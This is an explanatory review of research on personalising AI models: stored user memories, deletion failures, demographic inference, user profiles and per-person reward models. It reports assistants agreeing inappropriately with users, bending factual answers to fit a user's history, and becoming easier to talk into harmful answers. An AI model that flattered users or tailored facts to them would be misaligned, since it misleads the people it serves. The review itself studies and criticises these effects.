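Assistants that store their memories of users as text record sensitive facts more directly. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something, judging by words such as "remember" or "save". About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample. OpenAI's *Memory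 and new controls for ChatGPT* describes steps to stop the system from remembering details such as health unless the user asks it to.

Deleting an AI assistant's memories doesn't always remove them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. All five could still reveal some of the details after the researchers had deleted everything they could. The memories that users could inspect also contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

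No one could read a diagnosis directly from fifty numerical weights, so they would expose less than these memories do. But few users could spot a mistake in the weights.

### Guessing from demographics

A system with little data on someone's choices may rely on guesses about who they are. *DAIQ* (2025) asked three language models questions that gave no clue to the user's gender, then had them infer it anyway. Each model's ordinary answer was closer to the one it gave when told the user was that gender than to the one it gave when told the user was another gender. The models may therefore personalise without being asked.

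Demographics are often a poor guide to preferences. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that age, politics and education had statistically significant effects on people's own judgements of fairness, but gender did not. It found stronger evidence that demographics affect what people think the average American would say. In the PAMELA image study, demographic details did little to improve predictions. Tailoring a model's answers to a guess about someone's gender might therefore not make them suit that person any better.

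### Flattery and narrower advice

Recent studies of flattery put a description of the user in a language model's prompt and measure how its answers change. They don't train per-person reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about what personal rewards would do.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Agreeing with a user is often right, so the team at Meta labelled each claim in advance and counted only inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't explain the increase.

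*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement, with exceptions. Llama 4 Scout did not show this effect, possibly because it was bad at building profiles from past conversations.

Profiles can also narrow the advice people get. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, put 100 open-ended questions to models on behalf of 50 invented people. They pooled all the suggestions and marked which would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 gave 87% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34% with one. A shorter list may be what the user wants, but useful suggestions also went missing at different rates depending on gender, age and physical health, which is harder to defend.

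A reward model trained on one person's choices could learn to flatter that person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable responses in pooled human data. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbot responses, voters preferred the more agreeable response in 28% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 20%, with no difference in the rest. Excluding the pairs with no difference, they chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time.

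That average could hide large differences between people. Suppose a fifth of users choose the more agreeable response 95% of the time and the others have no preference. The average is again 59%, and a pooled model would learn to flatter everyone slightly. A per-person model would learn to flatter the first group heavily and the rest not at all, so the users who most like agreement would hear the least criticism. Nobody seems to have measured how much this preference varies between people, but researchers could, because Community Alignment includes annotator IDs.

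People's views can harden even with a single model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that when a language model and its users learn from each other, a whole population can become stuck in the same opinions. On this account, personalisation entrenches many separate sets of opinions instead of one shared set.

### When one model is enough

Dong and colleagues think personalisation is necessary only where users disagree a lot. If almost everybody prefers the same response, a personal score mostly adds opportunities for error. The same is true when a task has a defined goal. A user's preferences don't affect whether a tax calculation is correct. A user's preference for risky answers is also a poor reason to lower a safety standard that protects other people too.

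A single model is also easier to audit, because developers can test it once. With personalisation, a million users could have a million different reward models. If one in every 1,000 were seriously faulty, checking 100 at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding a faulty one.

Some designs avoid much of this problem. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so if all the shared scores rank a safe answer above an unsafe one, every user's score will too, and the auditor only has to check the shared scores. This doesn't work for the reward-feature model from Barreto and colleagues, where a negative weight can reverse a ranking.

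### Can developers personalise only the style?

A hybrid would hold everyone's responses to the same accuracy and safety standards and personalise only style or taste. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe responses.

How far personalisation can change which answer wins depends on whether the developer uses the shared model to filter answers or adds its score to the user's personal score. Suppose an accurate answer has a shared score of 2 and a flattering one has 0, but the user's personal score favours the flattering answer by 3. If the developer adds the two scores, the flattering answer wins, but if the developer first removes every answer with a shared score below 1, the flattering answer can't win, however much the user likes it.

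*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows the trade-off when a weighted total of scores includes a pooled model's prediction of which responses users will mark with a "Love" reaction. Giving this prediction 30% of the weight lowered helpfulness and safety scores. At 10%, helpfulness fell only minimally, and the "Love" score still rose substantially.

Barreto and colleagues point to another safeguard. With best-of-N sampling, a personal reward model can choose only among answers that the shared language model writes. This protection weakens as N grows. If 1% of the answers are unsafe and a user's reward model favours them, the chosen answer will be unsafe 15% of the time when N is 16 and 47% when N is 64.

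All these designs assume that style can be separated from substance, and the evidence for language is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for attractive qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning flattery. The supportiveness rule rewarded responses that "validate their views". They then trained copies of a small Llama model to show either a quality or its opposite. The supportive copy agreed inappropriately 6 points more often than its opposite, and the average gap across 20 qualities was 3 points. The team had picked those 20 because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and 20 random qualities had effects in both directions. So some styles affect substance and others may not. The paper also cites a 2026 *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate.

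Personalisation can change a model's factual answers even when nobody is trying to change its tone. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models sometimes answer factual questions to fit a user's history, and attributes this to an overlap between how the models represent users and how they represent facts. A correction applied while the model is answering recovered much of the lost accuracy and kept the personalised behaviour, so the overlap isn't complete. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) also reports a safety problem: harmless memories made assistants easier to talk into most kinds of harmful answer, especially when the assistants stored detailed memories instead of abstract ones.

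Even researchers who try to vary only personal fit find it difficult. In Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench, the answers that suited the user scored higher for helpfulness and also for factual accuracy, at 4.94 to 4.99 out of 5 compared with 4.55 to 4.72.

A style rewarded in one personality can also spread to users who never chose it. OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and its training accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. A more harmful habit, such as agreeing too readily, could spread the same way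 and would be harder to notice.

Separation should be easier for images, where a preference for watercolours rarely conflicts with a fact. Bai and colleagues' image method also leaves the image generator unchanged and uses each person's reward only when making that person's pictures. But users can still affect one another's results, because part of the reward model learns from everyone's choices.

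### What deployed products do

Widely used assistants personalise mostly by storing information about the user. Jarin and colleagues report that memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Replika, but not in Mistral's assistant. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes two methods. One is memory, and the other is custom instructions, where users write down what ChatGPT should know about them and how it should respond. Neither method requires a reward model for each user.

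Midjourney comes closer to the research on per-person rewards, because it learns from choices. Users rank pairs of images, and the service adapts new images to their taste. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200, although 2,000 will still improve it. One person can keep several profiles for different projects, which a model with a single set of weights per person couldn't represent. Users can apply another person's taste by adding their code to a prompt, according to Midjourney's *Personalization*, a guide to an earlier version.

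Midjourney didn't explain in its announcement how the ratings change the images. A profile could be a per-person reward model, or a vector that goes directly into the image generator without scoring anything. Researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind have published per-person reward models, including Bai and colleagues' method, in research that doesn't describe a product.
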